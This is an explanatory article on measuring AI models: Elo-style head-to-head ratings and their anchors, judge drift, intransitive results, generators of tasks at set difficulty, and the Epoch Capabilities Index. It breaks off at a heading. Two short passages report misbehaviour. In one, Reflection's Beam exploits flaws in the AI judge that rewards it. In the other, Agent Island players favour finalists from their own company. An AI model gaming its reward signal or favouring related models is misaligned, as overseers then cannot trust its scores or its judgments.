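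The same benchmark shows how much a score can depend on the choice of reference, in this case a human solution. On a task about momentum in tennis, 10 of 11 outstanding human papers concluded that momentum was real, but the paper that had served as the single reference concluded that it was not. Scored against all 11, a model gets 0.909 if it reaches the majority conclusion and 0.091 if it reaches the same conclusion as the old reference. The benchmark's developers concluded that the score depended on which valid statistical test a model used, and they exclude such tasks from the headline ranking.

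The choice of scoring formula usually matters less than the choice of reference. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) applied four scoring conventions to one system's results on 522 programming tasks and got averages between 0.297 and 0.322. Configurations ranked the same under all four conventions, but scores from different conventions were not comparable.

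### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Head-to-head comparisons remove the fixed ceiling. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for data of this kind. It gives each competitor a strength λ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

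Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. With R for a rating, the same probability is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the stronger side's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. Chess organisations update ratings after each game or event, whereas AI leaderboards generally calculate ratings from all the comparisons at once, using the values that make the observed results most likely.

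This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A comparison is therefore most informative when the two models are evenly matched, and each new strong model is also a suitably hard opponent for the next one. Artificial Analysis uses this in its own contests by first pairing models broadly to get rough ratings, then favouring pairings of similarly rated models.

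The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Models at 1000 and 1100 have the same predicted results as models at 1500 and 1600, so no number of comparisons can determine the level of the scale. Someone has to fix the level, usually by giving one model, called the anchor, a set rating. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, needs anchors for a similar reason.

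### GDPval-AA and its moving anchor

GDPval is a set of workplace tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, in the original scoring an expert in the field ranks a model's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which. In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version, models work as agents on 220 of the tasks, with a web browser and a computer to run code on. AI judges then compare the files that two models produce.

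When the company launched version 2 in June 2026, it set human expert performance at 1000. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a cheap model, a rating of 1559. If the rating formula holds for a gap this large, the judges would prefer the model's work to the human expert's in 96% of comparisons.

In September, version 2.1 replaced the human anchor with an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its highest effort setting, and fixed that model's rating at 1600. Artificial Analysis reports that the ratings shifted while the order of models largely stayed the same. But readers can no longer see how far a model is from a human professional, which was the most useful thing about the old anchor.

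A model anchor has a statistical advantage. At a 96% win rate, p(1 − p) is 0.038, less than a sixth of its value for evenly matched opponents, so comparisons with the human experts give little information about exactly how far ahead the strong models are. A mid-ranking current model is more evenly matched with the rest of the field, which makes comparisons with it much more informative. It will also need replacing if models keep improving, and the maintainer needs to keep the exact version, or at least its stored submissions, because versions with similar names can have different ratings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an October release, rates 1746, which is 146 points above the anchor that shares most of its name.

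Version 2.1 also changed how the company calculates ratings, adopting Crowd-BT, a form of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for mistakes by judges. Suppose a judge identifies the better of two submissions 90% of the time. If model A's work is truly better in 80% of comparisons, the judge will prefer it in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model would convert that 74% into a lead of 182 points, while Crowd-BT would recover the 80% and estimate a lead of 241. The same verdicts would therefore produce a lead about a third larger under Crowd-BT, with the models in the same order.

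Ratings can drift even without a new version. On 23 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a GDPval-AA rating of 1785 for GPT-5.5 at its extra-high effort setting. Six days later it listed the same model and setting at 1777. By 3 June, when Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890, its leaderboard had GPT-5.5 at 1769. The cause is unclear, but refitting all the ratings as new models are added can produce this drift.

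### AA-Briefcase and the return of a ceiling

AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis contest, has 91 private tasks in four simulated office projects. Models have to find what they need in thousands of emails, spreadsheets and chat messages. AI judges compare submissions on the quality of their analysis and presentation, and also check each one against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. The company turns the rubric results into simulated head-to-head matches and combines them with the analysis and presentation comparisons into one Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000.

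The rating has no upper limit, but the Intelligence Index needs a number between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with

normalised score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The maximum is therefore an Elo of 2500. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard, the top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has 1811. The table shows what different ratings contribute to the Index, where AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%.

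| Elo rating | Normalised score | Points in the Index |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 (GPT-5.5, medium effort) | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 1811 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 0.656 | 9.8 |
| 2500 | 1 | 15 |
| 2700 | 1 | 15 |

A model at 2700 should beat a model at 2500 in 76% of comparisons, yet both would add 15 points. Below the ceiling, 100 Elo points are always worth 0.75 Index points, so this part of the Index would lose its sensitivity suddenly when models reached the ceiling. The current leader is 689 Elo points below it. Artificial Analysis says it may change the conversion as models progress, but that would bring back the problem of two-reference rescaling. For example, if the company subtracted 1000 instead of 500, Claude Sonnet 5.5's contribution would fall from 9.8 points to 6.1.

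The rubric part of the rating has its own ceiling, because two models that both pass every check can only tie in their simulated match on the rubric.

Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model, so that old Index scores don't change. But two models added months apart may have been rated against different opponents and by different judges. Small drifts have little effect, since a shift of 16 points, the size of GPT-5.5's on GDPval-AA, would move the Index by 0.12 points. Larger changes to judges or fitting methods would matter more.

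### Chatbot Arena and Agent Island

The best-known contest of this kind is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public enter their own prompts and vote for the answer they prefer from two models. Its founders described it in 2024 and scored the votes with a Bradley-Terry model. The platform was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. It has separate rankings for text, images, documents, search and code. Developers still rely on Arena. When Reflection compared Beam with its rivals in November 2026, it ran each rival at the effort setting that ranked highest in Arena's chat results.

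Arena measures which models people prefer, and these may not be the most capable ones. GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index after its release in April 2026, but Claude Opus models held the top places in Arena's main rankings, and GPT-5.5 missed the top five in most of them.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) has models compete directly, without human judges, in a game that resembles the television programme *Survivor*. Seven AI players start under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations, argue for their own survival and vote one player out. The last two make a final pitch, and the eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy expects the design to resist saturation because a stronger player can always beat the leader, and to resist contamination because opponents adapt, which leaves no fixed answer to memorise.

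Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and fitted a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to games with more than two players. A player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of everyone in the game. Multiplying every skill by ten would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary here too. Murphy sets the scale by assuming that average skill is 1 before any games, rather than by using an anchor model.

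GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. Its predicted win rate against GPT-5.2 is 64%, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The contest clearly separated the leader from the other models, but the next two were nearly level.

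A contest can still saturate if models stop improving at the game. Murphy notes that the leaders would then trade wins without any pulling ahead. Something similar could happen when judges can no longer tell two excellent pieces of work apart. The top three models in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* score 1866, 1857 and 1856, each plus or minus about 26 points. Those results don't show whether the three models are equally good or the judges can't see the difference.

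### Changing judges and prompts

A model's score depends partly on the judge, and companies retire AI judges as they retire other models. GDPval-AA began with a single Gemini judge. When Google withdrew that model, Artificial Analysis switched to its successor. It brought in a panel of three judges in June 2026 and replaced the panel's models in September. If an old judge prefers model A to model B in 60% of comparisons and a new judge, reading the same files, prefers A in 70%, A's lead grows from 70 points to 147.

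Maintainers can limit the damage. Artificial Analysis draws its judges from three companies to reduce any bias towards models from the same family, and it always assigns a given rubric check to the same judge. Maintainers could also have each new judge re-grade a sample of old comparisons before it takes over, then measure the shift and correct for it.

Keeping the same judge forever is also a poor solution, because people's priorities can change as models improve. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks while it trained Beam. At first, raters' overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered everything relevant, but with stronger versions it depended more on whether the answer stayed focused. A judge tuned to the early ratings would have kept rewarding completeness after that change. Reflection recalibrated its AI judge from time to time, which kept it close to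 human opinion but made its early and late ratings less comparable.

Models can also learn to please a judge. In one of Reflection's early training runs, Beam's ratings peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited weaknesses in the AI system rewarding it. Regularly checking the judge against human raters is the best defence. In Reflection's in-house contest, which used 455 prompts and fixed GLM-5.2's rating at 1000, Beam reached about 1044. That rating predicted a 56.5% win rate over GLM-5.2, and human raters measured 56.3%. This is good evidence that an AI judge can stand in for human raters, but it comes from one pair of models compared on conversational tasks, so it doesn't validate the judges used for long office projects.

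The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of judge. On GDPval-AA, which tests office work, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 18 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is within the margin of error. On AA-Briefcase, which also tests office work, it is 139 points behind, enough for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to win 69% of comparisons. As with the Intelligence Index, changing the tasks can reorder the models even if the anchor and judges stay the same.

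### Changing opponents and intransitive results

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number per competitor is enough to predict every matchup. If so, changing opponents adds some random error to a rating but no bias. The assumption fails if results are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If each pair plays the same number of games, all three get the same rating, and the rating model wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Now a developer enters a near-copy of C. A usually loses to both versions of C, while B usually beats both, so A wins an average of 1.4 out of three matchups and B wins 1.6. B is now rated above A, although A still beats B 60% of the time. Developers who enter many similar models can therefore change the order of their competitors, even without meaning to.

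Agent Island provides some evidence that opponents matter in this way. In final votes between players from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the latter was not statistically significant. Since 11 of the 49 models were OpenAI's, its finalists often had other OpenAI models voting. Murphy acknowledges that this favouritism conflicts with the scoring model, which assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. It probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead over other OpenAI models, since they had the same advantage.

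None of this proves that AI models beat one another in cycles, and Reflection's data suggest that a single number can work well for conversation. Reflection analysed human ratings of nine qualities, such as clarity and tone, and found that one general factor dominated and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Maintainers can test whether a single number is enough by publishing each pair's actual win rate beside the rate predicted from the models' overall ratings. They can also limit how many versions of one model count as opponents.

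### Ratings that don't say what a model can do

A high rating means that a model's work is better than its rivals' work, which may all be poor. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating when the contest launched in June, about 720 points above Gemini 3.5 Flash, which implies that it would win 98% of comparisons between the two. Yet Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model passed more than half of the checks. The share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion is far more useful than its rating to a company deciding whether to give it a project without supervision.

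A human anchor is one reply to this objection, since it connects the ratings to work that employers already pay for, but the connection is only as good as the human sample and the judges. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, criticised GDPval-AA version 2 on its release for relying on AI judges and for the unclear basis of its human rating, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). The original GDPval avoided relying on AI judges by using human experts, who are slower and more expensive.

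A benchmark can also publish an absolute result beside the relative one. AA-Briefcase already has the data for a pass rate, because its rubric records which requirements each submission met. The pass rate shows how much of the job a model completes, while the Elo rating shows which of two models does it better. The pass rate will eventually saturate, as any percentage does, but the Elo rating can keep rising.

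## Generating tasks with adjustable difficulty

A pass rate stays useful for longer if maintainers can make the tasks harder as models improve. They can use a generator, a program or model that writes the items, to choose a difficulty setting, such as the number of steps in a puzzle, and produce as many items as they want at that setting. If strong models solve nearly all the ten-step puzzles, the maintainers can move to twenty steps. Because the kind of task stays the same, old and new results are easier to relate than when the questions are replaced.

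Newly generated items are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A program that builds a puzzle can usually compute the answer too, which avoids most of the wrong answer keys that accumulate when maintainers filter for hard questions. But someone has to raise the difficulty setting as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks built from templates were not significantly less saturated than others.

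Researchers published several influential problem generators for testing language models around 2024. DyVal produced mathematics and logic problems of adjustable complexity, and NPHardEval grouped nine kinds of problem by how much computation they require. GSM-Symbolic, from researchers at Apple, turned questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models' scores varied when only those details changed. GSM1k also checked results on GSM8K, using new handwritten problems that matched it, and some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, as Bommarito notes in *SHELF* (2026).

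Later generators added stricter checks on the answers. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) accepts several correct answers to a problem and takes account of how much text a model can write. The paper reports that none of the nine earlier reasoning benchmarks it compares does either.

### From template to checked answer

*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) presents a task generator from IBM, designed to test whether a model can work out what a series of code instructions produces without running them. The generator is simple enough to follow by hand.

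The template is a starting input followed by a chain of instructions, each of which acts on the previous result. The generator then samples the parameters. A random seed determines the input and picks instructions from a pool, and the program makes sure that an instruction that needs a number never follows one that produces text. Suppose the input is 4 and the chain has four instructions:

1. Give the next perfect square.
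2. Give the next prime number.
3. Divide by 7 and use the remainder to name a day of the week, with Sunday as 0.
4. Move every letter back one place in the alphabet.

The results are 9, 11, "thursday" and "sgtqrczx". The generator computes them by running reference code for each instruction, so the answer key is correct if the code is.

Puzzles that require a search need a solver instead. BeyondBench has 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku and logic grids. For the search puzzles, it uses programs that list every valid solution. The generator discards puzzles that have no solution, and if a puzzle has several, any of them counts as correct.

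The remaining steps are to choose a difficulty setting and to check that separate batches at the same setting are equally hard. PACIFIC can produce a new batch from a new seed, and Dreyfuss and colleagues say this preserves the target difficulty. But their experiment used a single seed, so it doesn't test that claim. One batch could easily contain more prime-number steps than another, and these may be harder than steps that shift letters.

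### The size of the problem space

Fresh items protect better against contamination when the generator can produce more different items. If it can produce N equally likely items and a model's training data contains M of them, the chance that a new item is already in the data is M/N. Srivastava and colleagues put N above 10¹⁵ for every task and M below 10¹², so the chance of a match is below one in a thousand.

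For some tasks that bound is very cautious. The arithmetic lists have at least eight numbers, each between −1000 and 1000, so even the shortest lists allow about 2.6 × 10²⁶ (2001⁸) combinations. For others, such as N-Queens, the bound looks too optimistic. In that task, a model places n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. The boards run from 4 to 12 squares a side, so there are only nine puzzles unless the generator adds starting constraints. With constraints, the paper's worked examples put the number above 10¹², but its summary of the hard tasks gives 10³⁰. If N were 10¹², M/N could be as high as 1, which would make the bound uninformative.

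Maintainers should therefore count distinct problems, not random seeds, because many seeds can produce the same puzzle. They should also discount superficial changes. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. BeyondBench creates new instances by changing the pegs' letters, but a model that has memorised the moves for pegs A, B and C needs little skill to swap in new letters.

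### What the difficulty settings change

Difficulty in PACIFIC depends mainly on two settings, the number of instructions and the target length of the final answer, which is measured in characters for text and bits for numbers. Dreyfuss and colleagues combined 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 instructions with target lengths of 3, 5 and 10 to make 15 benchmarks of 99 items each. They tested six models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and report that performance fell as the settings increased.

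BeyondBench has difficulty settings within each task and also groups its tasks into three broad levels. The easy suite covers tasks such as sums and averages, the medium suite covers number sequences, and the hard suite covers problems whose computation can grow exponentially with size. Across 101 models, performance fell sharply between levels. On the hard suite, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama-3.3-70B 27%. The suite could therefore separate these models from 2024 and 2025, but the scores don't show how today's models would perform.

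Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, use a setting that grows exponentially. Their benchmark asks AI agents to read, repair and write the weights of neural networks (the numbers that determine what a network does) without training them. A task's size at level L is

v(L) = v₀ × g^L

where v₀ is a base size and g is the growth factor. In one task, the agent has to find and remove neurons that can never activate. It has to trace the network's logic through 3 hidden layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2, so v₀ is 1 and g is 3. Level 3 would require 27 layers, but the benchmark currently has a cap of 24.

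Marasini and colleagues expect this growth to keep the benchmark from saturating, but the cap limits the task to two full steps and part of a third. Their published runs use only the default level and one seed, so they don't show how much harder each level is. At that level, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 over all 42 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.466, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.402 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.215. GPT-6.1 Sol ran on only 38 of the tasks. It scored 0.568 on those, and Opus scored 0.546 on the same tasks.

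The results also suggest that easier settings could be useful. All five models scored between 0.18 and 0.24 on the network compression tasks, while their scores for writing a network from scratch ranged from 0 to 0.86. Easier compression tasks might show differences between the models that don't appear at the default level, whereas harder ones would probably push all five scores closer to zero.

### Norming a generator

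A setting of 12 instructions has no fixed meaning until maintainers know how models perform at it. To norm a generator, they can run several reference models at several settings and fit a success curve to each model's results. The logistic curve of item response theory works here with the setting d in place of an item's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(h − d)))

Here h is the setting at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how quickly success falls as the setting rises. The maintainers report h as the model's score.

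Suppose d is the number of instructions in a task like PACIFIC's, and the fitted value of k is 0.347 for every model. The odds of success then halve with every two extra instructions. The table shows the success rates of three imaginary models.

| Model | h | 8 instructions | 12 instructions | 16 instructions | 24 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 1.5% |
| B | 16 | 94% | 80% | 50% | 6% |
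| C | 24 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 94% | 50% |

Models B and C are only six points apart at 8 instructions, where both are near the ceiling, but 44 points apart at 16. Their reported scores, 16 and 24, are the same whichever settings the maintainers used to estimate them, so nobody has to run C on easy items when it comes out. If C solves 80% of the items at 20 instructions, its odds of success are four to one, which is two doublings above even. Each doubling corresponds to two instructions, so h, the number of instructions at which the odds are even, is 20 + 4 = 24.

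Suppose the maintainers suspect that the first batch has leaked, and generate a second from a new seed. They run model A on 1,000 new items at 12 instructions, and it solves 42%, down from 50% on an equally large set from the first batch. The difference is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the original curve, model A solves 42% of items at about 12.9 instructions. The new batch is therefore about 0.9 instructions harder than its label, and the maintainers should add 0.9 to any h they estimate from it. Without this correction, a new model would look weaker than it is.

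With small batches, the maintainers would probably miss the problem. At a 50% success rate and 99 items in each batch, the 95% interval for the difference between two batches is about 14 points either way. Even if the scores matched exactly, one batch could be more than one and a half instructions harder than the other. To show that two batches match to within half an instruction, or about 4.3 points near the middle of the curve, the maintainers need just over 1,000 items in each. Generators can produce that many items cheaply, but running the models on them still costs money.

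If k differs between models, their curves cross, and the model with the higher h may be worse at easy settings. Maintainers should then publish the whole curve. Old reference models also become too weak for batch checks at high settings. Model A solves only 1.5% of items at 24 instructions, so maintainers need stronger reference models there.

### Asking for a question of a given difficulty

Some kinds of question have no obvious component, such as a disk or an instruction, that can be added to make them harder. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to write questions to a target difficulty.

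Researchers used a Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, based on the answers of 172 language models. They then trained a second model to predict difficulty from a question's wording, so that new questions don't have to be tested on models first. They also trained a question generator, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward that rose as the predicted difficulty got closer to the target. For each request, the generator writes 64 candidates, and the system keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target.

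The average gap between target and predicted difficulty was 0.12 in training and 0.15 in testing. On the Rasch scale, a question that is 0.15 too hard lowers the success rate of an evenly matched model from 50% to about 46%. An error that small would be an excellent result for a generator, but the same predictor supplied the reward, picked the best of the 64 candidates and measured the error. A question writer that had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes would also get a low error, so the true test is how often real models fail the questions.

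Truong and colleagues tested some of the generated questions on real models. They generated two sets of 1,000 questions for AIR-Bench, a safety test, and gave them to 35 models along with the original questions. Adding the generated questions barely changed the estimated abilities of the 27 models used for calibration (a correlation of 0.96 with the original estimates), but the combined set still contained the original questions. For the other eight models, abilities estimated from generated questions alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the original estimates. This is encouraging for such a small group, but it shows how models compare with one another rather than whether each question was as hard as requested. Safety questions may also behave differently from mathematics or programming questions.

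A reliable generator of questions with adjustable difficulty would be most useful in adaptive testing, which uses the model's answers so far to pick questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly. In simulations, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection. Truong and colleagues have built adaptive testing into HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, using existing questions whose difficulty they had already estimated.

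### Harder tasks or longer answers

A higher difficulty setting often makes the answer longer as well as the problem harder, and either could cause a model to fail. This was the main issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They took this as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning.

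In a reply that names Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author, Alex Lawsen argued that many of the supposed failures came from limits on output length or from ambiguous instructions, according to Srivastava and colleagues' summary. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Srivastava and colleagues estimate that each move takes about 12 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). A full answer therefore needs about 49,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 98,000 for 13. The Apple experiments had a 64,000-token limit, so no model could have written out the full answer for 13 disks, however well it understood the puzzle.

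Some of the puzzles were also impossible. In the river-crossing task, pairs of people had to cross in a boat under rules about who could be left with whom. There is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Running a solver on the puzzles before testing the models would have caught this.

Token limits don't explain the whole collapse. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that models began to reason less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. In the reply's tests, models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for 15 disks, but that program is in many textbooks, so they could have recalled it. The impossible puzzles and the ones with answers too long to write are invalid as evidence. The failures on shorter puzzles are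 real, but they don't show whether the models couldn't find the method or couldn't carry it out without a mistake.

A small chance of error on each move can make a model's success rate collapse as the number of disks grows. If a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves the puzzle with 8 disks in 77% of attempts, with 10 disks in 36% and with 12 disks in under 2%, even though the individual moves are no harder. Sustained accuracy is valuable, especially in an agent that works for hours, but benchmark designers who measure it shouldn't present the result as a limit on planning.

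BeyondBench uses token budgets to try to prevent the problem. It estimates how many tokens the prompt and solution will need, and reserves 15% of the model's limit as a buffer. If the puzzle doesn't fit, the program multiplies the puzzle's size by 0.8, rounds down and tries again. For the Tower of Hanoi, Srivastava and colleagues set a safe maximum of 8 disks for models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and suggest 10 for future models with 128,000.

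This is fair to each model but makes averages harder to compare. A model with a small limit may score 80% on puzzles of up to 8 disks, while a stronger model with a large limit scores 70% on puzzles of up to 10. Evaluators can solve this by publishing results separately for each size, or by reporting h from a curve fitted only to sizes every model can write out.

Maintainers can also test whether a setting makes tasks harder in any way other than making them longer. In PACIFIC, they could calculate how often a model gets an instruction right when the previous result was right. If that rate stays at 95%, the success rate on whole chains falls from 86% with 3 instructions to 46% with 15, only because the model has more chances to make a mistake. If the rate per instruction also falls, longer chains are making each step harder. Maintainers can hold answer length constant while they add instructions,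 because PACIFIC has a separate setting for it.

### Training on the generator

Developers can train a model on a generator's output even if the generator never repeats an item. Anyone who has the program can produce millions of examples and use them for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and the program's answer checker rewards correct answers. Reasoning Gym, a 2025 library with more than 100 generators, exists for this purpose. BeyondBench is also a public software package, so developers could train on it in the same way.

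Srivastava and colleagues accept that models may learn general strategies from similar problems, because they think such a model has learned the algorithm the benchmark is meant to measure. This is reasonable if the score only has to describe performance on those tasks. But it could mislead people who read the score as a measure of reasoning in general, because a model that has practised Sudoku for a million rounds may have improved at little else. Scores also become harder to compare, since one developer may have trained on the generator while another hasn't.

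Truong and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that a question's difficulty may reflect how far it is from the text a model saw in training, and they leave it for others to test. If they are right, tasks from every public generator will get easier over time, even at a fixed setting such as 12 instructions, as the generator's output and similar text spread through training data.

Overlap checks wouldn't necessarily catch this. Bommarito cites work showing that the usual search for matching strings of words can miss training on rewritten test questions. A better check is to keep part of the generator private. PACIFIC lets maintainers add instructions to its pool, so they could hold back a set and norm it to give older reference models the same h on public and private chains. If a new model then scores 24 on the public chains and 14 on the private ones, most of its apparent lead probably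 comes from practice on the public instructions. The private set will eventually need replacing if developers learn what it contains, but writing a few dozen new instructions takes far less work than writing thousands of new questions.

### Whether the scores carry over to real work

Generated tasks tend to be neater than real work. PACIFIC requires models to trace code without running it, although a programmer would normally run it. Dreyfuss and colleagues defend this as a core skill for coding assistants, and a model that can't follow a program step by step may well make mistakes when it edits one. But the score is weak evidence of what an assistant can do with its usual tools. In BeyondBench, taking tools away reduced overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano, so the gap between two models can depend heavily on a condition that users would never impose.

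SHELF compares synthetic and real material more directly. Bommarito used 25 language models to write 62,899 documents, each with a known subject, genre and audience, to test software that libraries might use for cataloguing. He then ran subject tasks on passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of human-written books, and on real catalogue records. The ranking of models carried over better than their absolute scores. He concludes that a library can use SHELF to help choose between models, but not to estimate how accurate a model would be on the library's own catalogue.

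That conclusion probably applies to many generators, but it may not hold for agents, because SHELF mostly tested embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching and sorting. Maintainers can check by running a dozen or so models on both the generated tasks and a smaller set of real ones. If the rankings disagree, a higher h isn't a useful guide for buyers, even if the maintainers have measured it precisely.

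### Items and evaluations written by models

Programs can generate only tasks that somebody has reduced to rules. A language model can write a reading passage, a legal case or an office email, but its items may be faulty or too easy. Bommarito cites a study by Gill and colleagues in which models wrote new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions met the guidelines for human question writers, but models scored higher on them than on the originals.

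The model that writes a test can also bias the results. Neural search systems tend to rank machine-written text above equivalent human text, and a test written by one model might favour others that write in a similar way. In SHELF's full collection, a single model wrote 47.7% of the documents. Bommarito therefore built a balanced subset of 18,345 documents, in which 15 models from 11 companies and laboratories worked from shared specifications and none wrote more than about 9%. Researchers can use this subset to check whether a model's score depends on who wrote the test. It can't remove a bias that all the writing models share, so maintainers also need some human-written items for comparison.

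Writing test items to a specification is easier than deciding what a test should measure. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how well models decide what to measure by asking them to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

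However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Since the staff still found no design useful, that bar must be lower than the standard for an evaluation they would run. The test is a good reason not to let a model design a whole benchmark yet. It is weaker evidence against model-written items, where people choose the skill and the format, a solver or expert checks the answers, and results from reference models show how hard the items are.

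Checking answers is the harder constraint. A generator needs a dependable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and much professional work has none. In another METR task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Generating more of these tasks won't help if nobody can grade the answers reliably.

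## Keeping one continuous scale while the tests change

Unlike generators, statistical models can put results from existing benchmarks, including old and saturated ones, on one scale.

Any single test measures only a narrow range of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Neither benchmark can show how far o3 is ahead of GPT-2. But if enough models from the years in between have been tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, their results show how much harder one benchmark is than another. Researchers can then compare GPT-2 with o3 even if the two were never given the same test.

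Maintainers could then retire a saturated benchmark without dropping the models it measured from the scale. They could also keep adding harder benchmarks, so the scale would have no maximum.

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this idea. Its announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes an index of nearly 40 benchmarks. The index now has 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

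### The formula behind the index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

performance = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the logistic curve of item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. It becomes a straight line if scores are converted to log odds, where s is the score as a fraction:

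ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

A score of 50% has log odds of 0, so the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 88% has log odds of 2, so the model's capability is 2/α points above the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4: ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
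|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row is the difference in log odds between scores of 20% and 80%, divided by the slope. The log odds rise from −1.39 to 1.39, a difference of 2.77, which gives 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML can separate models over a range almost three times as wide. Ho and colleagues connect the slope to the spread of difficulty within a benchmark, because a mix of easy and hard tasks makes the average score rise more gradually.

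The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but scores on many benchmarks don't, so Epoch AI rescales them first. Guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 60%. Epoch also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, which leaves a maximum of about 57%. A raw score of 40% therefore becomes 40/57, or about 70%.

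### Adding a new, harder benchmark

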